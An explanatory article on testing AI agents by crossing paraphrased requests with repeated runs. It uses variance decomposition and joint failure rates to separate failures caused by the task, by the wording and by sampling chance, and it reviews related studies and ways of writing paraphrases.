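# Do AI Agent Failures Follow the Task, the Wording or Chance? Comparing Paraphrases with Repeated Runs

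## Tasks, wordings and runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly calls tools, such as a database search or a payment system, to complete a task. An agent can fail because of the task itself, the user's wording or chance. A single success rate combines the effects of all three. To separate them, a tester has to word each request in several ways and run each wording several times.

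*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, breaks the loop into steps. The program first assembles a context from the user's message, the operator's standing instructions, the list of available tools and any material from memory. The language model continues that context with new text. The program reads the text as an action, carries it out and adds the result to the context before the model writes again. The tutorial's running example is a customer-support agent that can look up an order, issue a refund or hand the case to a person. People usually don't mind if a chatbot phrases the same answer differently on two days, but if this agent writes the name of a different tool, the customer might get a refund instead of being passed to a person.

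Most businesses that deploy agents rent the model from one of a few developers and add their own instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for example, lists Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's own service and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Agents at unrelated companies can therefore run on the same weights, the numbers that training fixed inside the model, and so can the thousands of sessions that one company's agent holds with its customers. The copies of one model working for different users at the same time make up a *fleet*. These copies share whatever weaknesses the weights contain, unlike human clerks, who misread requests in different ways.

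### One request in two phrasings

Suppose a customer writes "cancel my subscription" to an online service's support agent. The agent has one tool that stops a paid plan from renewing and another that deletes a customer's whole account, including saved files. It calls the deletion tool. Another customer, who wants the same thing as the first, writes "end my plan". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of phrases to illustrate a change of wording that should make no difference to an agent. The deleted account is an invented failure.

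The *task* is what the customer wants done, however they phrase it. It includes the starting state (an active paid plan, an account in good standing and some saved files) and the standard of success (the plan no longer renews, and the account and files are still there). A *wording* is a particular text that expresses the task. "End my plan" is a *rewording*, or paraphrase, of "cancel my subscription" because it asks for the same task, with the same standard of success. "Close my account" sounds similar but is a different task, because deleting the account would then count as success.

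A *run* is one execution of the agent on one wording. The operator's instructions and the tool list stay fixed from run to run, and each run has to start from the same state. In this example, the tester must restore the account after every run that deleted it. Otherwise the customer has nothing left to cancel in the next run, which makes it a different task.

### Three patterns of failure

If a tester writes ten wordings of the cancellation task and runs the agent ten times on each, the deletions could be distributed across those hundred runs in quite different ways.

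The agent might delete the account nearly every time, whether the customer writes "cancel my subscription", "end my plan" or "please stop charging me". The failure then comes from the task, which is the same in all three requests, so rewording is unlikely to prevent it. Perhaps the operator described the deletion tool in a way that makes it look like the right one for any customer who wants to stop paying.

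Alternatively, all ten runs of "end my plan" might delete the account while the other ninety runs cancel the plan correctly. Something in that phrase, possibly the word "end", leads the model to choose the deletion tool. This failure depends on wording, since it recurs when the phrase is repeated and almost any other phrase avoids it.

The deletions might also be chance failures, spread across the wordings at about one each. In that case, the text that led to one customer's account being deleted works correctly when the tester sends it again.

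Ten deletions in a hundred runs make a failure rate of 10 percent, whether all ten occur under "end my plan" or one occurs under each of ten wordings. Across a large set of tasks, the same rate could also come from one task in ten that fails every time. If the tester runs each of the ten wordings once and sees a single deletion, they cannot know whether the wording or chance caused it. If they run a single wording ten times, they can recognize bad luck but cannot tell whether the wording or the task is causing the failures. A *crossed test* addresses both problems by using several wordings of each task and running each wording several times. Real agents often show a mixture of these patterns, and measuring the mixture takes some arithmetic.

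### Why identical requests give different results

The first source of variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

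and the software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. This is sampling. The number $T$ is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads it over the alternatives.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a support agent is about to name its next action. Four candidates have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the temperature alone changes from column to column:

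| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With the same model and customer message, the agent denies the request in about 2 in 100 runs at temperature 1 and about 1 in 1,000 at temperature 0.5. If the last row of the table were a call to the deletion tool, the table would show a chance failure.

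A single token can change the rest of an agent's run. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, the finished text becomes an action, and the result of that action becomes part of the context for everything later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 software problems. Runs of the same agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. The runs averaged about 31 tool calls each, so an early difference had many steps in which to grow.

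The second source is the world outside the model. Databases and web pages change between runs, and a billing service may time out in one run but not another. If the tool that stops renewals does not respond, the agent may retry it and succeed in one run but call the deletion tool in another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) adds several sources within the test itself, including rate limits, rules for retries and timeouts, and scoring methods that accept approximate matches. Its experiments used a language model as the scorer, and the scores from such a model can vary too. A tester can remove much of this variation by running the agent against a frozen copy of its environment with recorded tool responses, as Hydari and Iqbal advise.

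### What remains at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. In practice, runs of the same prompt still produce different texts, though they would match if the arithmetic were exact and the tools returned the same results.

The reason starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The same batch gives the same result every time, but the batch depends on how busy the server is, which no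 single user can control or see. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the final digit can reverse their order.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the underlying routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions.

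Another server effect arises when servers store the computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuse it for later requests that begin the same way. This is common with agents, because each turn usually resends the conversation so far. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this reuse with requests sent one at a time, which rules out batching as a cause, and still finds divergence. The paper also notes that deterministic mode is off by default in SGLang, an open-source serving program.

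The text can change without changing the outcome. How often it changes also depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports changes about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero and under a tenth of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, both small, old models. For agents, though, the variation does affect the results. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran one whole evaluation ten times at temperature zero, the share of problems the agent solved ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. The experiment does not show how much of that spread came from the server and how much from the environment. None of their agents had a smaller spread at temperature zero than at the usual settings, and one agent's average success rate fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent when the temperature was set to zero. A tester who uses temperature zero for repeatability may therefore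 be testing a worse agent than the one customers use.

Testers cannot set the temperature on many current models. Anthropic instructs developers to leave the temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and Real Python, a programming site, reports that the company's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to use temperature zero throughout their tests, but had to accept the providers' default settings for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Since testers cannot turn the variation off, the practical option is to measure it by repeating runs.

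### Repetition and rewording in earlier research

Researchers documented language models' sensitivity to phrasing before today's agents existed. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues showed that some phrasings of a factual question reliably got the correct answer from a model while others failed. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some benchmarks. Those models are long out of date, and the figures are no substitute for measurements of current ones.

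Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, named the two effects that a crossed test has to separate. "Randomness inconsistency" is variation when the same prompt is run again, and "paraphrase inconsistency" is variation when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. They treated both as already familiar and presented a third kind as their own discovery, in which a model contradicts itself when asked first for the correct answers and then for the incorrect ones. To measure the first two kinds, they counted the distinct answers from five runs of one prompt and from five paraphrases. Answers to the paraphrases can also differ by chance, so the second count doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), who credit Ahn and Yin with the distinction, address this problem in *JudgeSense*, a study of language models that grade other models' output.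 They send each of two wordings twice, so they can compare the effect of rewording with the effect of repetition.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. Ahn and Yin found that several weaker models looked consistent only because they kept returning empty or invalid answers. A support agent that wrongly deleted the account every time, under every wording, would get a perfect score for consistency. When one user's agent fails, the operator wants to know how likely the next user's agent is to fail on the same task, given that it runs on the same model but may get the request in different words.

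## Three kinds of failure and the numbers that separate them

Three hypothetical customer-support agents each fail on 10 percent of their runs. Agent A always fails on 10 percent of its tasks, whatever the wording, and always completes the others. Agent B always fails on 10 percent of the wordings that customers might use for each task, and always succeeds on the others. Agent C has a 10 percent chance of failing on any run, whatever the task or the wording.

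Suppose a tester takes 100 tasks, picks one wording of each and runs it ten times. With agent A, about 10 tasks fail in all ten runs and the others never fail. Agent B produces the same pattern, but only because it fails on about 10 of the 100 wordings chosen. Agent C's failures are scattered, so about 35 tasks never fail, 39 fail once, 19 fail twice and 7 fail three times or more. Repeated runs therefore distinguish agent C from the other two but cannot tell A from B. A tester might conclude that ten tasks are beyond the agent, which is true of A, but B could complete those tasks if they were worded differently.

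If the tester instead writes ten wordings of each task and runs each wording once, Agent A stands out, with about 10 tasks that fail under all ten wordings. Agents B and C both show the scattered pattern. Each new wording has a 10 percent chance of being bad for B, and each run has a 10 percent chance of failing for C, so their counts of failures per task look the same.

If the tester runs each of the 1,000 wordings a second time, the results separate all three agents:

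| Expected result for 1,000 wordings, two runs each | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs fail | 100, all from the same 10 tasks | 100, spread over many tasks | 10, spread over many tasks |
| One run fails | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Neither run fails | 900 | 900 | 810 |

### Two joint failure rates

A few averages can describe any mixture of A, B and C. Let $p(t,w)$ be the probability that an agent fails on task $t$ under wording $w$. In the cancellation example, an agent that deletes the account whenever a customer writes "end my plan" has $p = 1$ for that wording and $p = 0$ for the others. Let $q(t)$ be the average of $p(t,w)$ over all wordings of the task, weighted by how often customers use each one. If one customer in ten writes "end my plan", then $q = 0.10$ for the cancellation task. The overall failure rate, $m$, is the average of $q(t)$ over all tasks.

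Two more averages describe how failures cluster. For the first, choose a task at random, choose one wording of it and run that wording twice. Each run fails with probability $p(t,w)$, so both fail with probability $p(t,w)^2$. The average over tasks and wordings is the *same-wording joint failure rate* (E stands for an average, and the subscript shows what it runs over):

$$J_{same} = \mathrm{E}_{t,w}\left[p(t,w)^2\right]$$

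For the second, choose a task at random, draw two wordings of it independently and run each once. Before anyone knows which wordings will come up, each run fails with probability $q(t)$, so both fail with probability $q(t)^2$. The average over tasks is the *cross-wording joint failure rate*:

$$J_{para} = \mathrm{E}_{t}\left[q(t)^2\right]$$

For agent A, $J_{same}$ and $J_{para}$ are both 0.10, because if one run of a task fails, every other run of it fails too. For agent C, both are 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Agent B has a $J_{same}$ of 0.10, because a bad wording fails again when it is repeated, but a $J_{para}$ of 0.01, because two customers would each have to use a bad wording independently.

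### Dividing the variance into three parts

Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the variance here is $m - m^2$, or $m(1-m)$. Adding and subtracting the two joint failure rates leaves the total unchanged and gives

$$m(1-m) = \left(J_{para} - m^2\right) + \left(J_{same} - J_{para}\right) + \left(m - J_{same}\right)$$

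Each bracket is a variance in its own right. The first is the part due to meaning:

$$J_{para} - m^2 = \mathrm{E}_t\left[q(t)^2\right] - \left(\mathrm{E}_t\left[q(t)\right]\right)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(q(t)\right)$$

It measures how much the failure rate differs from task to task once the wordings have been averaged out, and it is zero if all tasks are equally hard. The second bracket is the part due to wording:

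$$J_{same} - J_{para} = \mathrm{E}_t\left[\mathrm{E}_w\left[p(t,w)^2\right] - q(t)^2\right] = \mathrm{E}_t\left[\mathrm{Var}_w\left(p(t,w)\right)\right]$$

This is the spread between the wordings of a single task, averaged over tasks. The last is the part due to chance:

$$m - J_{same} = \mathrm{E}_{t,w}\left[p(t,w)\left(1 - p(t,w)\right)\right]$$

A run that fails with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so this part is zero only if every wording of every task either always fails or always succeeds. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three parts by twice applying the law of total variance, which divides any variance into a part between groups and a part within them.

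For the three imaginary agents the total is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and each agent has all of it in a different column:

| | $J_{same}$ | $J_{para}$ | Meaning | Wording | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Agent C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Variances cannot be negative, so $m^2 \le J_{para} \le J_{same} \le m$. An estimate that falls outside these limits must come from sampling error or a false assumption.

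### An older version of the problem

The first bracket is much older than language models. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions of one program, expecting that the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee analysed this strategy in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985). *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) restates their central idea, that some inputs are harder than others for any team. Two independently written versions fail independently on any particular input, but on an input drawn at random, the probability that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. This is the formula for $J_{para}$ if tasks replace inputs and differently worded requests replace versions.

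The result means that versions written by independent teams don't fail independently. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Similarly, if two customers who have never met phrase the same request in their own ways, an agent that fails on one phrasing is more likely than usual to fail on the other.

Popov and Littlewood call the software model essentially conceptual because its parameters are difficult to estimate. Estimating them is more practical for language-model agents, because a tester can rerun an agent or reword a task far more easily than a company can commission another program.

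They also describe a later extension in which two teams work by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between how hard tasks are for one method and how hard they are for the other, which can be negative. The counterpart for agents would be two groups of customers who phrase requests differently, such as English and Spanish speakers writing in their own languages. If the agent mostly fails on different tasks in the two languages, it could fail both an English speaker and a Spanish speaker with the same task less often than independence would predict. For two customers from the same group, the average rate of joint failure can't be lower than independence predicts, because $J_{para}$ cannot fall below $m^2$.

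### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that wordings are drawn independently from those users would write. If a tester uses only complete, polite sentences, $q(t)$ may not apply to customers who type three words on a phone. Customers' wordings can also share a source. If a help page tells people to write "end my plan", many of them will copy it, and the probability that two customers fail together moves from $J_{para}$ towards $J_{same}$.

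Every wording also has to express the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) sets out a related model for evaluations that use language models. It requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If the rewordings of "cancel my subscription" included "close my account", a change of task would be counted as an effect of wording.

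Messing's model applies one set of prompt variants to every item, so it can separate a variant's average effect across all items from its effect on particular items. This usually isn't possible with user requests, because a paraphrase such as "end my plan" has no counterpart among requests to change a delivery address. The wording part here therefore combines both effects.

The other main assumption is that runs are independent once the task and wording are fixed. Suppose the billing service goes down for an hour. If the tester repeats each wording several times in quick succession, all the repeats of a few wordings will fall within the outage and fail together. This raises $J_{same}$ and makes chance failures look like failures that depend on the wording. If the tester runs all the wordings of one task together, the outage also raises $J_{para}$ and makes the task look hard.

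### A worked case

Suppose an agent has $m = 0.10$, $J_{same} = 0.07$ and $J_{para} = 0.04$. The square of $m$ is 0.01, so the three parts are

- meaning: 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03
- wording: 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03
- chance: 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03

They add up to 0.09, as they should.

The joint failure rates also give the probability of a second failure after one run has failed. Another run of the same wording fails with probability $J_{same}/m$, or 70 percent, and a run of the same task in different words fails with probability $J_{para}/m$, or 40 percent. On an unrelated task, the agent fails at its usual rate of 10 percent. A second customer who rephrases the failed request is therefore less likely to see the agent fail than one who repeats the first customer's words, but still four times as likely as a customer with an unrelated task.

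Here is one set of 100 tasks that produces these numbers:

- 2 tasks fail on every run.
- 16 tasks fail every time under a quarter of their wordings and never under the rest.
- 16 tasks fail on a quarter of their runs, whatever the wording.
- 66 tasks never fail.

If customers bring each task once, the agent fails 10 times on average. Of these failures, 2 come from tasks that always fail, 4 from bad wordings and 4 from chance. The three parts of the variance are equal even though these counts are not, so the parts do not show how many failures of each kind occur. The meaning part also includes the difference in difficulty between the 32 tasks that sometimes fail and the 66 that never do.

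A quite different agent can produce the same three rates. Of its 200 tasks, 25 fail under 40 percent of their wordings, another 25 fail on 40 percent of their runs, and 150 never fail. Again $m$ is 0.10, $J_{same}$ is 0.07 and $J_{para}$ is 0.04, though no task fails under most of its wordings. The two agents are equivalent for predicting whether two customers will both encounter a failure. An operator who wants to find the tasks that the agent fails however customers phrase them needs each task's own failure rate.

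### What repeats and rewordings can measure

Estimating $J_{para}$ takes only one run per rewording. Ten wordings of a task, run once each, give 45 pairs of runs, and the tester can check whether both runs in each pair failed. A tester who only wants to know how likely the agent is to fail on the same task for the next customer doesn't need to run any wording twice.

However, one run per rewording cannot separate the wording part from the chance part. In the worked case, the tester would know that $m$ is 0.10 and $J_{para}$ is 0.04, which gives a meaning part of 0.03 and a remainder of 0.06. The wording part could be anything from zero to 0.06. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their figure for the effect of prompts as an upper bound. To split the remainder, the tester has to run at least some of the wordings more than once.

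Repeating a single wording per task would give the tester $m = 0.10$ and $J_{same} = 0.07$ but not $J_{para}$, which could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.07. After one customer's failure, the chance that a customer who phrases the same task differently also fails could then be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent.

The smallest crossed test has two wordings of each task and two runs of each wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang used this design to study models that grade other models. Four runs give little information about any one task, but four runs on each of many tasks are enough to estimate how much the task, the wording and chance each contribute to failures.

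### Intraclass correlation

Published studies often report clustering as an *intraclass correlation*. The medical statistics paper *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* (Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the correlation between two observations from the same group. If observations within a group are otherwise independent, it also equals the share of total variance that lies between groups.

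For runs that either fail or succeed, it follows directly from a joint failure rate. The covariance of two runs is the probability that both fail minus $m^2$, and dividing by the variance turns it into a correlation:

$$\rho_{same} = \frac{J_{same} - m^2}{m(1-m)} \qquad\qquad \rho_{para} = \frac{J_{para} - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

$\rho_{same}$ groups runs by wording, while $\rho_{para}$ groups them by task, with a freshly drawn wording for each run. In the worked case, $\rho_{same}$ is 0.06/0.09, or 2/3, and $\rho_{para}$ is 0.03/0.09, or 1/3. Both are 1 for agent A and 0 for agent C. For agent B, $\rho_{same}$ is 1 and $\rho_{para}$ is 0.

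A reader can use a published correlation $\rho$ to predict repeat failures. After one failure, another run in the same group fails with probability $m + \rho(1-m)$. With $m$ at 0.10, a correlation of 2/3 gives 70 percent and a correlation of 1/3 gives 40 percent, as before.

Groups can be nested within larger groups, as wordings are within tasks. Bottomley and colleagues give an example from a malaria trial, with data on 428 children in 209 households and six villages. The correlation in whether children carried malaria parasites was 0.47 within households and 0.28 within villages. Children who share a household also share a village, so the household correlation includes any similarity due to the village. If researchers had visited only one household in each village, they could not have separated household effects from village effects, and might have attributed the whole 0.47 to differences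 between villages.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran up to 64 trials of each question, using only one wording per question, and interpreted the variance between questions as task difficulty. That variance also includes any effect of the wording. For agent B, whose tasks are all equally hard, this method would give a correlation of 1 and attribute all the variance between tasks to difficulty. In the worked case it would give 2/3, while the correlation between users who phrase the task differently is 1/3. Mustahsan and colleagues describe values from 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate reliability and values below 0.50 as poor, so 2/3 would count as moderate and 1/3 as poor.

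Other recent studies of variance make the same two-way division. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "data variance", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction variance", which comes from the model's sampling. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 from repeated runs on a programming benchmark. These figures are suited to estimating how precise a benchmark score is and how much more repetition would help, but they give only an upper limit on the correlation between runs when users phrase the same task differently.

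The correlation also depends on which tasks are in the test. Mustahsan and colleagues point out that a low value can mean that the agent is erratic or that the tasks are all about equally hard. Adding impossible tasks will usually raise the correlation even if the agent stays the same.

### Two published metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues publish separate scores for consistency across repeated runs and robustness to rewording. At first sight, the two scores seem to distinguish all three imaginary agents.

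*Outcome consistency* comes from running each task five times with the same prompt. If $\hat{s}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the score is

$$C_{out} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{s}_t - 1\right)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

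*Prompt robustness* compares accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the original ones, and the cap prevents the score from exceeding 1:

$$R_{prompt} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{para}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{0}},\ 1\right)$$

With enough runs, and with original wordings that are neither better nor worse on average than the paraphrases, the scores would be:

| | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
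|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 |
| Agent C | 0.64 | 1 |
| Agent in the worked case | 0.88 | 1 |

Outcome consistency depends only on the chance part of the variance, $m - J_{same}$. Because $(2s-1)^2$ equals $1 - 4s(1-s)$, the score approaches $1 - 4(m - J_{same})$ as the number of runs grows. With only five runs, an agent looks somewhat steadier than it is, because a few runs often agree by luck. Agent C would average about 0.71 with five runs, compared with 0.64 with many runs.

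Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with 60 percent accuracy and high outcome consistency succeeds on a fixed subset of tasks, which makes it easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. That is true of agent A. Agent B has the same perfect consistency score, but it fails on certain wordings of every task. If the operator withdrew the tasks that agent B failed in the test, it would still fail at the same rate on the remaining tasks.

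Prompt robustness is 1 for all three agents because it compares the average success rate on the original wordings with the average on the paraphrases. Agent B succeeds on 90 percent of each, even though it fails completely different tasks in the two sets.

The score falls when the paraphrases are harder on average than the originals. Benchmark instructions are often tidier than what customers type, so an operator can take a drop as a sign that the benchmark overstates the agent's accuracy in real use. But the score doesn't show what kind of failure caused the drop. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 percent on the originals to 80 percent on the paraphrases, for a score of 0.89. One agent could get that score by always failing on a fifth of the paraphrases, and another by failing at random on a fifth of its paraphrase runs.

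Published consistency scores are comparable only if they use the same formula. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. In March 2026, Princeton University's *Methodology* page for the project's online dashboard gave a different formula, which divides the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. As a result, a task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if even one differs. With five runs per task, agent C would score about 0.59 under this formula.

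The limitation lies more in the summary scores than in the experiment. Rabanser and colleagues ran each original instruction five times and also wrote five paraphrases of each task. The repeated runs contain information about $J_{same}$, and the paraphrased runs about $J_{para}$. A tester with the result of every run could count how often two runs of the same task fail together, first for identical prompts and then for different paraphrases. With identical prompts, both runs would fail in about 10 percent of pairs for agents A and B and 1 percent for C. With different paraphrases, both would fail in about 10 percent of pairs for A and 1 percent for B and C.

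## Writing rewordings that leave the task unchanged

A single rewording that changes the task can spoil a crossed test. If the set of rewordings for the cancellation task includes "close my account", a perfect agent will close the account every time it gets that text, and will look like agent B because of the tester's mistake.

A set with too little variety causes the opposite error. If the set consists of "end my plan", "End my plan." and eight more near-copies, an agent that misreads the word "end" will fail on all of them. $J_{para}$ is then close to $J_{same}$, and the tester wrongly concludes that the agent can't handle cancellations.

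### Paraphrases written by a model

The easiest way to get rewordings is to ask a language model. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, telling it to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. That is too many to check by hand, so they looked for indirect signs that the paraphrases had kept the meaning. The models they tested gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew, and average accuracy was 54 percent on both the first and the fifth paraphrases.

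Neither sign is strong evidence. The number of distinct answers can't fall as the set grows, and paraphrases that changed the question would also raise it. Accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases would also match if both changed the question equally often. Lunardi and colleagues plan to add manual checks and paraphrases written by users.

A faithful paraphrase may still make a task easier. Romanou and colleagues found that most of the models they tested lost little accuracy on paraphrases from GPT-4o. They suggest that models may cope well with this kind of change, or that model-written paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language or resembling the text that models handle best. If the second explanation is right, a test that uses only model-written paraphrases will underestimate the effect of wording on real users.

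*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The models wrote in a more uniform style, cooperated more and tended to give all their details at the start, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a scale of resemblance to human customers from 0 to 100, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The study covers whole conversations, so agents may have succeeded more often with the models because of the extra cooperation and detail as well as the phrasing.

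The bias also varies with the task and the customer being simulated. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a tester can't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

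### Back-translation, templates and noise

Back-translation uses software to translate a request into another language and then back into English. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside model paraphrases to test agents. Back-translation varies the sentence structure and vocabulary without anyone having to ask for a particular style. But it won't produce the shorthand of a customer typing in a hurry, and it can shift the meaning of precise terms. For example, "End my plan" could return from German as "terminate my tariff", because German phone companies call a plan a *Tarif*.

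A template is a fixed sentence with a gap for the details of each task. A handful of templates can serve a whole test, so a person can read them all. Templates are a good model of text that an operator writes once and sends with every request, such as "Answer the customer's question below", but a poor model of customers' messages, because customers choose their words to suit what they want.

Generated typos and spacing errors imitate careless typing, but the noise can be much heavier than in real users' messages. By default, Brittlebench, the test suite of Romanou and colleagues, gives every word a 50 percent chance of a typo. Noise can also damage the material the agent has to work on. In Brittlebench's programming tests, models copied the broken words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. For a support agent, a typo in an order number would change the task.

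Added text needs particular care because it can change the task. Raj and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences and web addresses into instructions, and an agent should ignore these. For software tasks, their insertions could also include time limits or reminders to follow standard coding practices. A time limit is a new requirement, so an agent that cuts its work short to meet it is following its instructions.

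### Requests from real users

Real requests have the right style by definition, but they often contain less information than test instructions. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) collected 718 opening requests from developers' recorded sessions with coding agents. They compared these with 1,229 problem descriptions from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. Of the real requests, 88 percent contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7 percent of the benchmark descriptions. Most real requests (87 percent) were casual, while 94 percent of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

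A tester can't use such requests directly in a crossed test, because two developers rarely want the same change to the same code. Kim and colleagues therefore rewrote benchmark problems to resemble real requests. They sorted the sentences in each problem description by the kind of information, such as the desired behaviour or the steps to reproduce a bug. They then made versions with different combinations of this information and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in the most common style of the real requests. This produced 381 families of requests, with the same fix for every request in a family.

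The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points when the requests were short and realistic instead of long. Missing information seems to explain most of the loss. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while changing only the style had small effects that varied by model. A tester who treated the short requests as paraphrases of the long ones would have blamed the wording for failures that came from missing information.

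Writing every request in the most common style leaves out customers who write differently. For routine services, an operator's own logs are a better source of wordings. Thousands of customers ask to cancel the same kind of plan, and the logs show how often each phrase occurs, which gives the weighting for $q(t)$. The operator still has to work out what each customer wanted, perhaps from later messages, before grouping requests into one task.

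A tester who has no logs can ask several people to phrase each task. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups play the customers in all 165 of their tasks, which gave three human versions of each. People who read a brief may borrow its phrases, so the brief should describe the customer's situation without giving them a sentence to copy.

### Checking that the task is the same

Each rewording has to lead to the same end state, whatever its source. Before collecting any rewordings, the tester should write down that end state, including anything that must not change, such as the customer's saved files. The tester can then ask, for each one, whether a careful human assistant who saw only the rewording would aim for that end state.

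Each rewording also has to keep the same information, including names, amounts, dates and limits. In a longer conversation, this applies to everything the customer writes. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which tests simulated customers, points out that a customer changes the problem by revealing a detail too early, inventing a fact or stopping too soon, even if the agent's score stays the same.

If the agent has to return an answer, the rewording must also keep the same answer format and polarity, which is the meaning attached to each answer. "Is this order eligible for a refund?" and "Is there any reason to refuse a refund on this order?" concern the same decision, but a "yes" to one corresponds to a "no" to the other.

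Bellibatlu and colleagues made this mistake in the first version of JudgeSense, their test of models that grade other models' output. One instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was "no". Other instructions asked whether the response was accurate, so the correct answer was "yes". A grader that answered both correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. The error came to light because the rate of apparent contradictions was almost identical for every model. When very different models fail on the same wording at the same rate, the wording is a likely cause.

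They later withdrew that version. The new one has an automatic audit that checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, give each answer the same meaning, use vocabulary from the right task and are not near-duplicates. All twenty instructions passed. The audit can't establish that two instructions require the same judgement. It treats "factually correct" and "accurate" as synonyms because its designers listed them as such, and no independent person or model has scored the forty instruction pairs. Some pairs also differ in reading difficulty by as much as 3.7 school grades, which could make one instruction harder to follow than the other.

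### How well readers can judge equivalence

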